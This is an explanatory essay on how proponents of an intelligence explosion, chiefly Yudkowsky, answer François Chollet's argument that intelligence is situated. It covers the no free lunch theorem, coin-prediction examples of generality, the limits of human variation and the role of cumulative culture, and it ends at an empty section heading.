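# How proponents of an intelligence explosion answer the argument that intelligence is situated

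## What is the situated-intelligence argument, and what does it deny?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI so effectively that years of progress happen in months or less. The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI, which is then better at building AI. Proponents hold that such an explosion is possible or likely, though many of them dread it. The situated-intelligence argument, an objection from within machine learning, holds that intelligence depends on a body, an environment, tools and a culture, so improving a mind alone yields limited gains. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, made the argument in a 2017 essay. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered it almost paragraph by paragraph the same year.

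### Good's machine and Yudkowsky's seed

The idea that Chollet attacks goes back to I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Alan Turing. In 1965 Good imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, Good wrote in the passage that opens Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). He also wrote that human survival depends on building the machine early, in a line quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*. In a longer extract on Bookmate, he says the machine would be the last invention people need to make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

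Good's argument is only a few sentences long, and much of the later dispute concerns what he left out. He doesn't say how much each machine would improve on the last. If successive machines gain 10 points of ability, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, each is better than the last, but the total gain never passes 20. He also compares his machine to a single person, whereas people design computers in large groups, using inherited tools and knowledge. Chollet's objection starts from the possibility that a machine could beat the cleverest individual at everything and still fall short of the community that built it.

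Yudkowsky coined the term "seed AI" in 1998. Chollet describes a seed AI as a first machine slightly better than humans at general problem-solving, which then designs better AIs and soon surpasses people by orders of magnitude. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky accepts this as more or less what he meant. This starting point is much lower than that of Good, who assumes a machine already far above us, so a seed AI must reach that level through repeated self-improvement.

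By 2017 Yudkowsky preferred the broader question of how a thinking system's power grows with more resources and further optimisation, which he called capability gain. Self-improvement was only one input to that growth. He pointed to Go-playing programs, which had just become much stronger without anything he would count as a seed AI. An objection to self-improvement therefore leaves part of his concern unanswered.

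AI companies have since adopted the phrase "recursive self-improvement". *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) describes it as AI models finding ways to improve themselves and build their successor. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in the phrase is. This is a fair question, since what improves at an AI company includes staff, chips and data as well as a program. Chollet had raised a similar question nine years earlier.

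### Chollet's argument in four steps

Chollet published his essay on Medium as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion" and later changed "impossibility" to "implausibility".

1. Intelligence is specialised to a situation. Chollet cites the no free lunch theorem (averaged over all possible problems, no problem-solving method beats any other) and then turns to animals. An octopus is good at being an octopus, a human at being human. Put a newborn human brain into an octopus and it might not last a few days, because it comes with built-in expectations of grasping hands, a sucking mouth and eyes in a moving head. Children who grow up outside human culture, he adds, never properly acquire language afterwards. If a mind works only together with its body, surroundings and upbringing, then tuning the brain alone resembles speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while every workstation keeps its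 old pace.

2. Brains are not what limits individual achievement. If they were, people with extreme IQs would live lives far outside the normal range and solve problems that everyone else thought hopeless. Mostly they don't. A gifted person ten thousand years ago, with no writing and a language of a few thousand words, had little to apply the gift to. Chollet's own summary, which Crivello quotes in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, names the environment as the present bottleneck, meaning the input whose scarcity limits progress however plentiful the others are. A superhuman AI brain in a human body would then probably accomplish about as much as a smart person does. Chollet gave the point a face in a 2019 interview, in the part excerpted as AI Podcast Clips' *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*: Einstein became Einstein because a genius met a big problem at the right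 time, and without that meeting he might have stayed a patent clerk.

3. Most human intelligence lies outside the brain. It sits in books, computers, mathematics, institutions and other people. Out of billions of human brains, none has designed an intelligence greater than itself, a premise that Mind Matters (2018), an online magazine on natural and artificial intelligence, picked out for quotation. Civilisation as a whole may manage it. But each AI that civilisation produces will then stand where each of us stands now, as a contributor to a collective effort that it cannot outdo alone.

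4. Self-improving systems already exist, and they do not explode. Better robots build better robots, empires use conquered resources for further conquest, and invested money earns more money to invest. Science produces instruments that speed up science. Chollet holds that such systems tend to improve along a straight line or an S-curve, because whenever one part gets better, some other part starts to hold the whole back. Science is his main case, with ever more resources going in and, by his reading, steady progress coming out.

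He concludes that civilisation has long been improving itself recursively, and that AI will become part of this process without changing its roughly linear pace.

Chollet's position is more careful than the essay's first title suggests. He expects civilisation to build superhuman AI, and in the full 2019 interview, Lex Fridman Podcast's *François Chollet*, he calls recursive self-improvement "absolutely a real thing". But he denies that one fast-improving part can make the whole system improve at the same speed. He imagines a device that measures its own acceleration and adds thrust in proportion. Air resistance limits its speed, and if someone removes the air, another limit takes over, in the end perhaps the speed of light. Showing that AI is clever, or even general, does not answer this argument, because a brilliant machine may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

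The steps differ considerably in how much evidence supports them. For the first, Chollet offers a theorem about all conceivable problems, a thought experiment about an octopus, and reports of feral children, for which he calls the evidence relatively scarce. The fourth draws on long records of real institutions, though people dispute whether those records show linear progress.

### Impossible, unlikely, or spread across society

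Readers can draw three different conclusions from the essay, each of which needs different support: that an intelligence explosion cannot happen, that it probably won't, or that improvements in AI will come from work spread across a whole society.

Showing that an intelligence explosion is impossible requires a premise that holds for every machine anyone could build. The theorem in step 1 is that general, but only because it counts every possible problem equally, including countless ones that never arise in the actual world. Of the other steps, step 4 comes closest, since Chollet writes that other parts of a system will "inevitably" become bottlenecks. But he infers this from a handful of cases, which can make something improbable but not impossible. A bottleneck also implies a ceiling, and the argument doesn't establish how high that ceiling is. Chollet's device stops accelerating at some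 top speed, which could be very high. Years of progress could happen in months well before an AI reached its limit.

Steps 2 and 4 support the weaker conclusion that an explosion is unlikely. Gifted people have not taken over the world, and science has not shown runaway growth, so perhaps AI won't do either. The strength of this argument depends on how closely an AI resembles a gifted person or a scientific community, and people can reasonably disagree about that. Chollet claimed no more than this in 2019. He called the comparison with science his intuition, said it was not a mathematical proof, and described his aim as questioning a dominant narrative. The essay's later title fits that aim much better than the first one did.

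Step 3 naturally supports the claim that improvement is diffuse. But an explosion is defined by how fast improvement happens, not where. Thousands of firms, laboratories and chip factories, all using AI systems, could together make a decade's progress in a year. Diffusion counts against an explosion only if progress also keeps the steady pace described in step 4. Yudkowsky makes a related objection to the same part of the essay. He argues that Chollet assumes AIs can add only a little to the improvement of AI, then infers a diffuse process from that assumption without offering new support for it.

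The argument therefore depends mostly on step 4. The first three steps mainly concern what a single mind can do, and a proponent who expects the explosion to happen across an industry could grant most of them. Yudkowsky is close to that position, since he sees little difference between one agent and a hundred as long as the whole behaves coherently from the outside.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "intelligence." Chollet's first complaint in 2019 was that the case for an intelligence explosion treats intelligence as a property of an isolated brain, like the height of a building. Yudkowsky answers that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that anyone who dislikes calling this an intelligence gap can call it something else. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to compare the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast,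 and found that disagreements over existential risk from AI came mainly from beliefs about causes and from forecasts. The same seems true here. Even without the word "intelligence," there is still the causal question of how much AI research as a whole would speed up if the thinking part got much better.

### What Chollet says now

Chollet's views have shifted since 2017, most visibly on generality. In the essay, he said that there is no such thing as general intelligence. In 2019 he told Lex Fridman that all intelligent systems have some degree of generality, though each remains specialised in one category of problems. He saw no reason why human-level intelligence would never arrive, but did not think it was close. In a 2025 talk, covered in The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*, he argued that simply enlarging models had reached its limits and that the field was moving towards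 systems that adapt to new problems and work out solutions independently.

The larger change is in his own research. Chollet now runs Ndea, a research lab trying to replace the usual training of neural networks with a search for the shortest symbolic program that explains the data. Summify's *François Chollet*, a machine-made summary of an interview he gave in March 2026, reports that he predicts artificial general intelligence by about 2030 and thinks it could be a program of fewer than 10,000 lines working on a large store of knowledge. It also reports that he gives his own approach perhaps a 10 to 15 percent chance, and that the approach puts recursive self-improvement ahead of scale and aims for continuous improvement without humans in the loop. Because the summary is machine-made, it is better evidence of his general direction than of his exact words.

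This is quite a change from the 2017 essay, in which Chollet asked whether future superhuman AIs would be able to develop AI greater than themselves and answered no, no more than any of us can. A lab that wants systems to improve without people in the loop is betting on something close to the opposite. But it is not yet betting on an explosion. The summary doesn't forecast runaway progress, and someone can build a self-improving machine and still expect it to run into friction, which was Chollet's position in 2019. Even the 10,000-line program partly fits his old view, since the engine is small and most of its knowledge is stored outside it.

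AI systems now score highly on ARC-AGI, Chollet's test of adaptability, which uses puzzles they have not seen before. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on the second version rose from 24.03 percent to 91.25 percent in a year. On the third version, which places an agent in small interactive worlds with no stated rules or goal, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100 percent with a special test setup. These results weaken the view that AI is a collection of narrow specialists. They have little bearing on step 4, because a puzzle score does not measure how much one generation of AI speeds up the next.

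Other researchers have also argued that friction slows self-improvement. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay from March 2026, accepts that AI models are becoming central to AI development, but argues that as a developer puts more computing power and agents into a problem, a larger share of the effort is lost or repeated. This is the same argument as step 4, made without the octopus example.

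### What Yudkowsky set out to show

Yudkowsky writes that his reply "doesn't try to carry the entire case for the intelligence explosion". He asks whether the conclusion of each of Chollet's arguments follows from its premises, and he insists that a bad argument is still bad even if its conclusion is true. For the positive case, he refers readers to his longer essay, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". Even if every one of his rebuttals succeeded, readers would still need a reason to believe in an explosion.

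He also concedes that any learner needs some experience before it can handle a particular problem, and he knows of no major technical writer, himself included, who thinks that a mind can solve problems independently of its situation. He objects that Chollet's premises do not settle how much experience is needed. An AI learning to control an octopus's body might need three days or three decades, and the speed of progress depends almost entirely on that difference.

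Yudkowsky, the philosopher Nick Bostrom and later writers have made these replies:

- The real world is regular enough for one mind to do well across a very wide range of its problems.
- Human brains are all much alike, so the achievements of the cleverest people do not mark the limit for a different kind of mind.
- The human brain is far from the physical limits on computation.
- A machine can run faster than a brain and can copy what it has learned.
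- Chimpanzees depend on their surroundings too, so an argument from such dependence would also have ruled out humans; this is a proves-too-much reply, which faults an argument because the same reasoning would exclude something we know to be true.
- On Bostrom's equation, the speed of improvement depends on the effort going in as well as on the difficulty of each further step, and a system that improves itself adds to the effort.
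- Capable agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them.
- AI is already speeding up the work of building AI.

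## Is there such a thing as general intelligence?

Chollet holds that there is no such thing as general intelligence, and that a theorem proves it. If he is right, an AI can't become vastly more capable in general, because there is no general ability to increase. Proponents use the term in a fairly modest sense, to mean the ability to learn and solve problems across a wide range of real-world environments. Whether the theorem applies to that ability depends on how it counts problems.

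### What the no free lunch theorem assumes

According to the theorem, no problem-solving method beats any other on average. This result depends on counting every possible problem equally, including problems in which the past has no connection with the future.

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give a version that anyone can check by counting. Suppose a hidden rule turns each whole number from 0 to 18 into a number in the same range, and a learner has seen that 4 becomes 4, 8 becomes 8 and 11 becomes 11. Most people would guess that 0 becomes 0. But about 288 quintillion rules fit the three observations, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers, about 15 quintillion for each. One of these rules adds (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11) to x and keeps the remainder after division by 19, which turns 0 into 9. If every rule counts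 equally, 9 is as good a guess as 0.

Experience doesn't help either. A learner may have met a thousand problems in which the simple rule was correct, but Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies to the series of problems as a whole, so this record doesn't make the simple rule any more likely to be correct on the next one. They add a toy model of evolution, in which each creature is born with one fixed rule and dies at its first wrong answer. If every rule was equally common in the original population, the creatures that survive three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

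So the theorem proves far more than Chollet needs. Under its assumption, nobody can learn anything from evidence, so nobody can learn from the history of science that progress tends to be steady. Anyone who expects the future to resemble the past has already dropped the assumption. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes in his reply for MIRI, called the theorem trivial and thought it a bad sign that Chollet cited it.

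A more careful version of Chollet's claim still holds. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) points out that any claim to learn "generally" presupposes a distribution of tasks, meaning some account of which problems turn up and how often, so no learner is general without qualification. Proponents can accept this because their definition loosely specifies a distribution, namely the problems of the real world. They then have to show that one learner can be more general than another in that world.

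### Four ways to predict a coin

Yudkowsky makes his case with the example of predicting flips of a coin that may be biased or follow a pattern. The crudest predictor always gives heads a probability of 0.73.

Laplace's rule of succession uses a coin's past flips to predict the next one. After M heads and N tails, it gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2). That is 1/2 before any flips, 5/6 after four heads in a row, and 151/227, or about two-thirds, after 150 heads and 75 tails. The rule assumes that the coin has a fixed bias and that every bias is equally likely at the start.

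A person can also notice the order of the flips, while Laplace's rule only counts heads and tails. If a sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, the rule settles near a 1/3 chance of heads and its predictions never improve, but a person soon sees the pattern and predicts almost every flip.

Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, considers every computer program that could describe the sequence of coin flips, either exactly or as a set of odds. Each program gets a starting weight that halves with every extra bit of length. Programs that predict badly lose weight as the flips come in, until short programs that have predicted well dominate the forecast. Given enough flips, Solomonoff induction would learn any pattern that a short program can generate. For example, it would learn to predict flips that spelled out the digits of pi in binary, which a person would probably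 mistake for noise.

The table shows the probability each predictor gives to heads on flip 101. The first coin has landed heads 73 times in 100 and the second 7 times. In the repeating sequence, flip 101 is tails.

| Predictor | Coin with 73% heads | Coin with 7% heads | Repeating heads, tails, tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rule | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.725 | 0.078 | 0.343 |
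| Person | about 0.73 | about 0.07 | near 0 |
| Solomonoff induction | about 0.73 | about 0.07 | near 0 |

Each predictor handles nearly everything the one above it handles, and more. No predictor beats the fixed rule on the coin that rule was designed for, but Laplace's rule does almost as well within a couple of hundred flips and also works for coins with any other bias. Yudkowsky calls this an informal ordering from less to more general, and says it would be perverse not to recognise it.

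The extra generality does make some predictions worse, as the theorem requires. Yudkowsky's answer is that the lunch may not be free, but it is "not all that expensive". If all sequences are equally likely, ten heads in a row has a probability of 1 in 1,024. Laplace's rule raises this to 1 in 11 by making other sequences less likely. Any particular jumble of five heads and five tails, for example, falls from 1 in 1,024 to 1 in 2,772. The rule therefore gains a factor of 93 on the regular sequence and loses a factor of less than 3 on the jumbled one.

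*Solomonoff induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) gives the general form of this trade-off. A predictor can combine the forecasts of a pool of other predictors, shifting weight towards those that do well. The combined forecast does worse than the best predictor in the pool by at most a fixed amount, which depends only on that predictor's starting weight. If that weight was 1/1,024, the probability that the combined forecast gives to the whole sequence is always at least 1/1,024 of the probability the best predictor gives it, however long the sequence runs.

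### What the ordering leaves unproved

Nobody can build a predictor that fully implements Solomonoff induction, because it would have to know which of infinitely many programs will ever produce an answer, and no computer can work that out in every case. Sterkenburg uses an argument from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show that better engineering can't remove this limit. For any predictor that a computer can run, we can construct an endless sequence of coin flips by calculating the predictor's forecast for each flip and then choosing an outcome to which it gave no more than an even chance. A computer can generate this sequence, but the predictor never learns it. Every predictor that anyone can build therefore fails to learn some computable sequences, and to that extent Chollet is right.

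But the same construction also yields a more general predictor, which is an equal blend of the original and one that knows the troublesome sequence. By the penalty rule, the blend gives every sequence at least half the probability that the original gave it, and it learns a sequence that the original could not. So for every buildable predictor there is another that is more general, and the mathematics sets no limit at the human level. The extra generality may add nothing useful, though, because the new sequence may never occur.

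Defining simplicity is also a problem, because a program that is short in one programming language may be long in another. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that with a suitable language, any preference can pass for a preference for simplicity. Yudkowsky notes that the choice of language changes the evidence needed by only a bounded amount. The bound can be large, though, when the competitor is a specialised method that draws on background knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore measure simplicity from an "information vantage point", which covers everything a learner has stored or can look up. Another predictor can then do better only to the extent that its code already contains information about the data.

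Books, tools and records are all part of a learner's vantage point, and they are much of what Chollet means by its situation. The mathematics supports his claim that they matter, but it doesn't show that a machine would be slow to acquire them.

Finally, the ordering doesn't account for how hard it is to make a mind more general. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* dismisses no free lunch theorems as uninteresting, because nobody needs a mind that performs well in all environments, only in most of them. It then raises a more worrying possibility, that generalising intelligence is very hard. Institutions and people working with computers both have blind spots, which are perhaps symptoms of one underlying difficulty. The coin example makes a strong case that minds more general than ours could exist, but it gives no evidence about whether AI systems could get from one to the next quickly,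 which an intelligence explosion also requires.

### A human brain in an octopus

Yudkowsky uses rules for predicting coin flips to analyze Chollet's thought experiment about a newborn human brain in an octopus. The motor cortex, the part of the brain that controls movement, might resemble the fixed rule, which always gives heads a probability of 0.73. Or it might resemble Laplace's rule after seeing 72 heads and 26 tails. In that case, its built-in expectations would slow its adaptation to the octopus body but not prevent it. Laplace's rule would also start at 0.73, but with a coin that lands heads 7 percent of the time, its estimate would fall to about 0.13 after a thousand flips and below 0.08 after ten thousand.

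Only an experiment could settle which view is closer to the truth, and Yudkowsky doubts that the answer matters much. If people practised controlling an octopus-like robot from a console, he expects that their full ability to learn would serve them better than the motor cortex alone. People drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which their ancestors never encountered. They could also train a machine learning program to control the robot's eight arms, which he considers the closest parallel to what a seed AI would do.

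The cars and aeroplanes are weaker evidence than they look. Engineers design a cockpit around human hands, feet and eyes, so the machine is adapted to the pilot at least as much as the pilot is to the machine. Yudkowsky's other example is the Moon, where people can walk and octopuses can't, because regularities that people learned on Earth still hold there. But astronauts brought their own air. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, observe that almost all of our plans would quickly fail in interstellar space, the deep sea or the middle of the sky. On this view, people could walk on the Moon because they took part of Earth's environment with them, not because they had become general enough to do without it.

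Astronauts could survive on the Moon only by taking a piece of Earth's environment with them, but somebody had to work out which piece to take. The engineers who designed the spacesuits had never been to the Moon, so they had to predict conditions there from rules they had learned elsewhere. General intelligence is supposed to make that kind of prediction possible. An AI that had to build equipment before it could work in a new place would be limited in the same way as people, who have achieved a lot despite that limit.

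### LeCun and Hassabis

The dispute resumed in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was about to leave his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense because human intelligence is itself highly specialised. His main example was chess, which he said people play badly because their brains lack the memory to search through many lines of play. He said we don't notice that we are specialised because "we're general in all of the problems that we can imagine", and there are many that we cannot imagine (quoted in Sullivan, 2025, *Is the quest for artificial general intelligence misguided?*).

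Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* covers both sides. Hassabis granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree in the problems it learns from. But he argued that brains and large AI models are approximately Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer that can run any program, so in principle they could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. On chess, he was more impressed that people had invented it, using brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

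Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define "universal intelligence" as a weighted sum of an agent's performance in every possible environment. Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) set out the formula in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*. Hassabis was right that an agent can be general without excelling everywhere.

His own argument is weak, however, because a cheap laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program, and nobody would call it intelligent for that reason. The relevant measure is how much a mind can learn with the time and data it has.

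*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, makes this argument. It says that even if brains are roughly Turing machines, people with finite memory, time and attention handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems". But this is again a share of all possible problems, and nearly all of those are patternless, like the quintillions of rules that fit three observations. The sliver could still include most of the problems anybody will ever want to solve.

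Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to replace the goal of artificial general intelligence with "superhuman adaptable intelligence", meaning a system that can learn to exceed people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people cannot. They would measure it by how fast it acquires new skills. They expect specialised designs to do better than general ones, because a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. For example, they think we should use different AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry.

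Goldfeder and colleagues accept that learning several tasks together can improve performance when the tasks share an underlying structure, and can harm it when they compete for the same capacity. They also point to models that send each query to a specialised part of one larger system. Because these models combine breadth with specialisation, the choice between general and specialised systems is less stark than the laundry example suggests.

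The change of name makes little difference to whether an intelligence explosion could happen. AI research is a task that people do, so a system that met the new definition could learn to do it better than they can. And if specialized systems do outperform general ones, one of them could specialize in AI research. A system that was excellent at designing AI could drive recursive self-improvement even if it couldn't do laundry.

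### Does an explosion need a single scale?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, argues that people can talk about an intelligence explosion using only an ordinary, fuzzy concept of intelligence. He compares intelligence to strength. People who are strong in one way tend to be strong in others, and it makes sense to call one person stronger than another, even though strength isn't one exact quantity and a person can have a powerful grip and weak legs. Mental abilities also tend to go together. Alexander adds that AI developers have done best by giving a general-purpose learner more computing power and data, after which many abilities improve at once. If designing AI is one of those abilities, the idea of a feedback loop in which AI improves AI is at least coherent.

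This argument defends the use of the term "intelligence" but does not establish whether an intelligence explosion will happen, because a fuzzy quantity can grow explosively or level off. In *On the impossiblity of intelligence explosion*, for example, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2017) finds the focus on "intelligence" unhelpful and agrees with Chollet that people who changed history rarely did so through intelligence alone. Yet he expects progress to keep accelerating, because scientists use their results to build better tools for science.

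Chilson and Schwitzgebel dispute the assumption that abilities go together. Abilities may go together in people, but AI systems have what the two philosophers call strange intelligence: far above us at some things, below us at others, with occasional blunders that few people would make. Suppose one system scores 90 in mathematics and 30 in handling objects, while another scores 60 in both. The first leads by 72 to 60 if mathematics counts for 70 percent of the total, but trails by 48 to 60 if it counts for 30 percent. Chilson and Schwitzgebel see no non-arbitrary way to choose the weights. They also point out that a curve of exploding intelligence has intelligence on its vertical axis, so it can't be plotted without a way to rank systems by intelligence.

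The coin predictors escaped this problem because each one nearly matched its predecessor on everything. People and AI systems aren't related in this way, so Yudkowsky's ordering can't simply be extended to them. "Human level" is also an imprecise marker. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports that Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini models, would probably have called today's models artificial general intelligence if he had seen them seven years earlier.

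All this is a good reason to distrust statements such as "a thousand times smarter than a human". It is a weaker objection to an intelligence explosion defined as years of AI progress in months, because researchers can measure progress in other ways, such as by the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard. Chilson and Schwitzgebel don't deny that AI can be highly capable. They treat general intelligence as a matter of degree in many dimensions, and argue that an odd mistake, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle, doesn't disprove it in a machine, just as optical illusions don't disprove it in people. They doubt that any machine will surpass people at virtually every intellectual task, but an intelligence explosion doesn't require such a machine.

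Oldenburg and colleagues distinguish realists, who think intelligence is a single capacity, from pluralists, who think it is many capacities with no common measure. Better test scores are unlikely to end the disagreement, because when larger models do better on a wide range of tests, realists see progress towards general intelligence while pluralists see a series of separate improvements. Pluralists point to desert ants, which find their way home by tracking distance and direction. This method works well on featureless ground but would fail badly in a forest, so pluralists see no sense in ranking it against other ways of navigating. But if every strategy that works in its own setting counts as intelligence, every surviving species is intelligent and the word no longer distinguishes anything. Oldenburg and colleagues conclude that pluralists should ask about more specific properties, such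 as how dangerous a system is.

The ability most relevant to an intelligence explosion is skill at AI research, and unevenness in that skill could matter a great deal. AI research includes writing code, choosing experiments and judging whether a surprising result is real. If a system were superb at writing code but poor at judging results, people would still have to judge them, which would limit how fast AI systems could improve their successors.

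## Do the limits of individual people bound what a machine could do?

Some people have much more general intelligence than others. Chollet observes that most of these people lead ordinary lives, and infers that a superhuman AI brain wouldn't achieve much on its own either. Yudkowsky disputes the observation slightly, but he objects mainly to applying it to machines.

### How much people differ

Aaronson answered the observation by citing von Neumann, Newton and Einstein, who solved problems that had defeated everyone else, though none of them took over the world. Chollet claims only that exceptional intelligence doesn't bring "proportionally exceptional power", which is hard to test because IQ scores rank people without measuring how much intelligence they have. An IQ of 160 isn't twice as much intelligence as an IQ of 80, so nobody can say how much power would be proportional to it.

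Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, notes that John von Neumann, a mathematician who intimidated other geniuses of his time, did far more than twice the scientific work of an average person without having a brain twice the size. Yudkowsky doesn't credit brain size for this. Its correlation with IQ is about 0.3, so it accounts for only about 9 percent of the variation in scores, and most of the explanation for von Neumann's output must lie elsewhere.

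In his reply for MIRI, Yudkowsky relies more on how alike human brains are. Einstein's brain wasn't 100 times larger than other people's, or 10,000 times faster. It also couldn't have contained a large piece of mental machinery that other people lack, because sexual reproduction keeps breaking such machinery up.

Suppose a new ability needs ten parts, each built by a different gene, and gives no benefit unless all ten are present. If each gene occurs in half the population, one person in 1,024 has the full set. That person's children get some of their genes from the other parent, so on the simplest assumptions a child has a 75 percent chance of getting each part and less than a 6 percent chance of getting all ten. Natural selection therefore favors each gene only very weakly, because a carrier benefits only if the other nine are present too, which happens once in 512 cases. If 90 percent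 of people already had each of the other nine, the tenth would be useful about 39 percent of the time, and it would spread.

So complex machinery has to spread one part at a time, with each new part adding to what nearly everyone already has. By the time the machinery is complete, nearly everyone has nearly all of it. Yudkowsky compares people to cars of the same make and model, with small differences in size and trim and the occasional missing part.

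This argument covers only abilities that need all their parts at once. Much of the variation in intelligence may instead come from many genes that each add a little. If there were 1,000 such genes, each worth one point and present in half of us, the average person would score 500, and about two-thirds of people would score between 484 and 516. The best of eight billion people would score about 600, although someone with all of these existing genes could in principle score 1,000. Real genes are messier, and nobody knows whether gains would keep adding up so far from the average. But even a very large population covers only a small part of the range that its genes allow.

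Yudkowsky thinks we can learn very little from von Neumann's life about a mind with 100 times his brain, thinking a million times faster. Von Neumann would have looked much the same, he argues, whether or not such a mind could do enormous things. Suppose someone starts out thinking such a mind is equally likely to be powerful or weak. She also thinks a career like von Neumann's was certain if the mind would be weak, and 90 percent likely if it would be powerful. His career should then lower her estimate that it would be powerful from 50 percent to about 47 percent.

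That is fair for a mind 100 times the size, but less so for a seed AI, which begins only slightly above the human level. The record of gifted people is better evidence about small increases in intelligence than about huge ones. If the ablest scientists achieved no more than average ones, a slightly abler machine wouldn't help much either. Aaronson's three examples suggest that the ablest do achieve more, though three is a small sample. In Go, at least, human limits were a poor guide to what a machine could do. No person could have worked out the game alone and then beaten the masters, but a program did so in three days.

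### The chimpanzee reply

Yudkowsky also asks why Chollet's reasoning wouldn't have ruled out human beings. The inference runs as follows:

1. The most intelligent people do not have power in proportion to their intelligence.
2. If the most intelligent members of a species lack such power, then no other kind of mind will have it.
3. So a superhuman AI will not have it.

The rule in line 2 leads to a false conclusion when applied to chimpanzees. Even the cleverest chimpanzee doesn't build rockets, so the rule implies that no other kind of mind does either. But people build rockets, so the rule must be false.

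The reply challenges only the rule that the range within one species limits what a differently built mind can do. It doesn't address line 1, and it accepts that minds depend on bodies, surroundings and upbringing. Chimpanzees are a good counterexample because they depend on these too. The reply gives no positive reason to think that an AI will be to us as we are to chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky applies the same test to two smaller points in the essay. Chollet suggests that a brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, and that people with very high IQs may be more prone to certain mental illnesses for a related reason. Yudkowsky replies that the coordination problem would equally "prove" that people can't be much smarter than chimpanzees. He would also expect exceptionally clever chimpanzees to have more neurological disorders than ordinary ones. Any animal far from the norm of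 its species is operating outside the conditions that selection prepared it for, so it breaks down more often, regardless of how intelligent other designs could be.

Chollet can, however, narrow the rule to the case he was imagining, a superhuman brain in a human body in our world. Under the narrower rule, a better brain gains little if its body and culture stay the same. The Moon landing doesn't refute that, because astronauts and chimpanzees differ in their culture as well as their brains. Chollet writes that a smart human raised in the jungle is "but a hairless ape". The chimpanzee reply now depends on what causes the gap between the two species.

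### What people owe to culture

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that humans owe their success as a species mainly to their "collective brains" rather than to innate intelligence. By this he means the ability of human groups to connect with one another and learn across generations. On his account, people have a cumulative culture, in which knowledge and technique build up because each generation learns from the last.

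In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) ask the reader to imagine being stranded in November on King William Island, in the Canadian Arctic, where winter temperatures average between −25 and −35 °C. To survive, you would need tailored caribou-skin clothing, sewn with bone needles that make holes narrower than the thread. You would also need a snow house with a long entrance tunnel, which can keep the inside at 10 to 20 °C, and a stone lamp that burns seal fat through a moss wick. To eat, you would have to find a seal's breathing hole under the snow and wait over it with a harpoon in the dark, sometimes for hours.

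In the 1840s, Sir John Franklin's expedition became trapped in the ice at King William Island, where the Netsilik Inuit had lived for centuries. The crew had a large library, food for three years, and two years to learn how to survive there, but all of them died. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent the winters of 1903 and 1904 on the same island. He asked the Netsilik to teach him, and his crew survived.

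People can also lose such knowledge. An epidemic in the 1820s killed the older members of an isolated Inuit group in north-west Greenland, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. For about 40 years the group had no kayaks, fishing spears or bows. They remembered that these things existed but couldn't work out how to make them, until visitors from Baffin Island reintroduced them. Other practices are beyond individual discovery because the harm they prevent is hard to notice. *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages* gives the example of bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Long leaching and toasting make it edible, but the traces left by careless cooking are too small to taste and cause harm only over years.

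These cases are good evidence that a clever individual can't do what a culture does. The evidence that chimpanzees lack anything comparable is also fairly strong. *The origins of human cumulative culture* reports no sign that chimpanzee techniques build up beyond tools with three parts. The contrast is smaller for simple traditions. According to *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, researchers keep adding to the list of chimpanzee traditions, and any of us could have invented many human traditions alone.

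If Henrich is right, brains of modest power achieved the Moon landing by drawing on a vast external store, as Chollet describes. A proponent who cites the landing against Chollet is then giving one of the best examples of his view. But Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee at planning, causal reasoning and understanding other minds. They deny only that this is enough to explain our success.

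### Testing toddlers and apes

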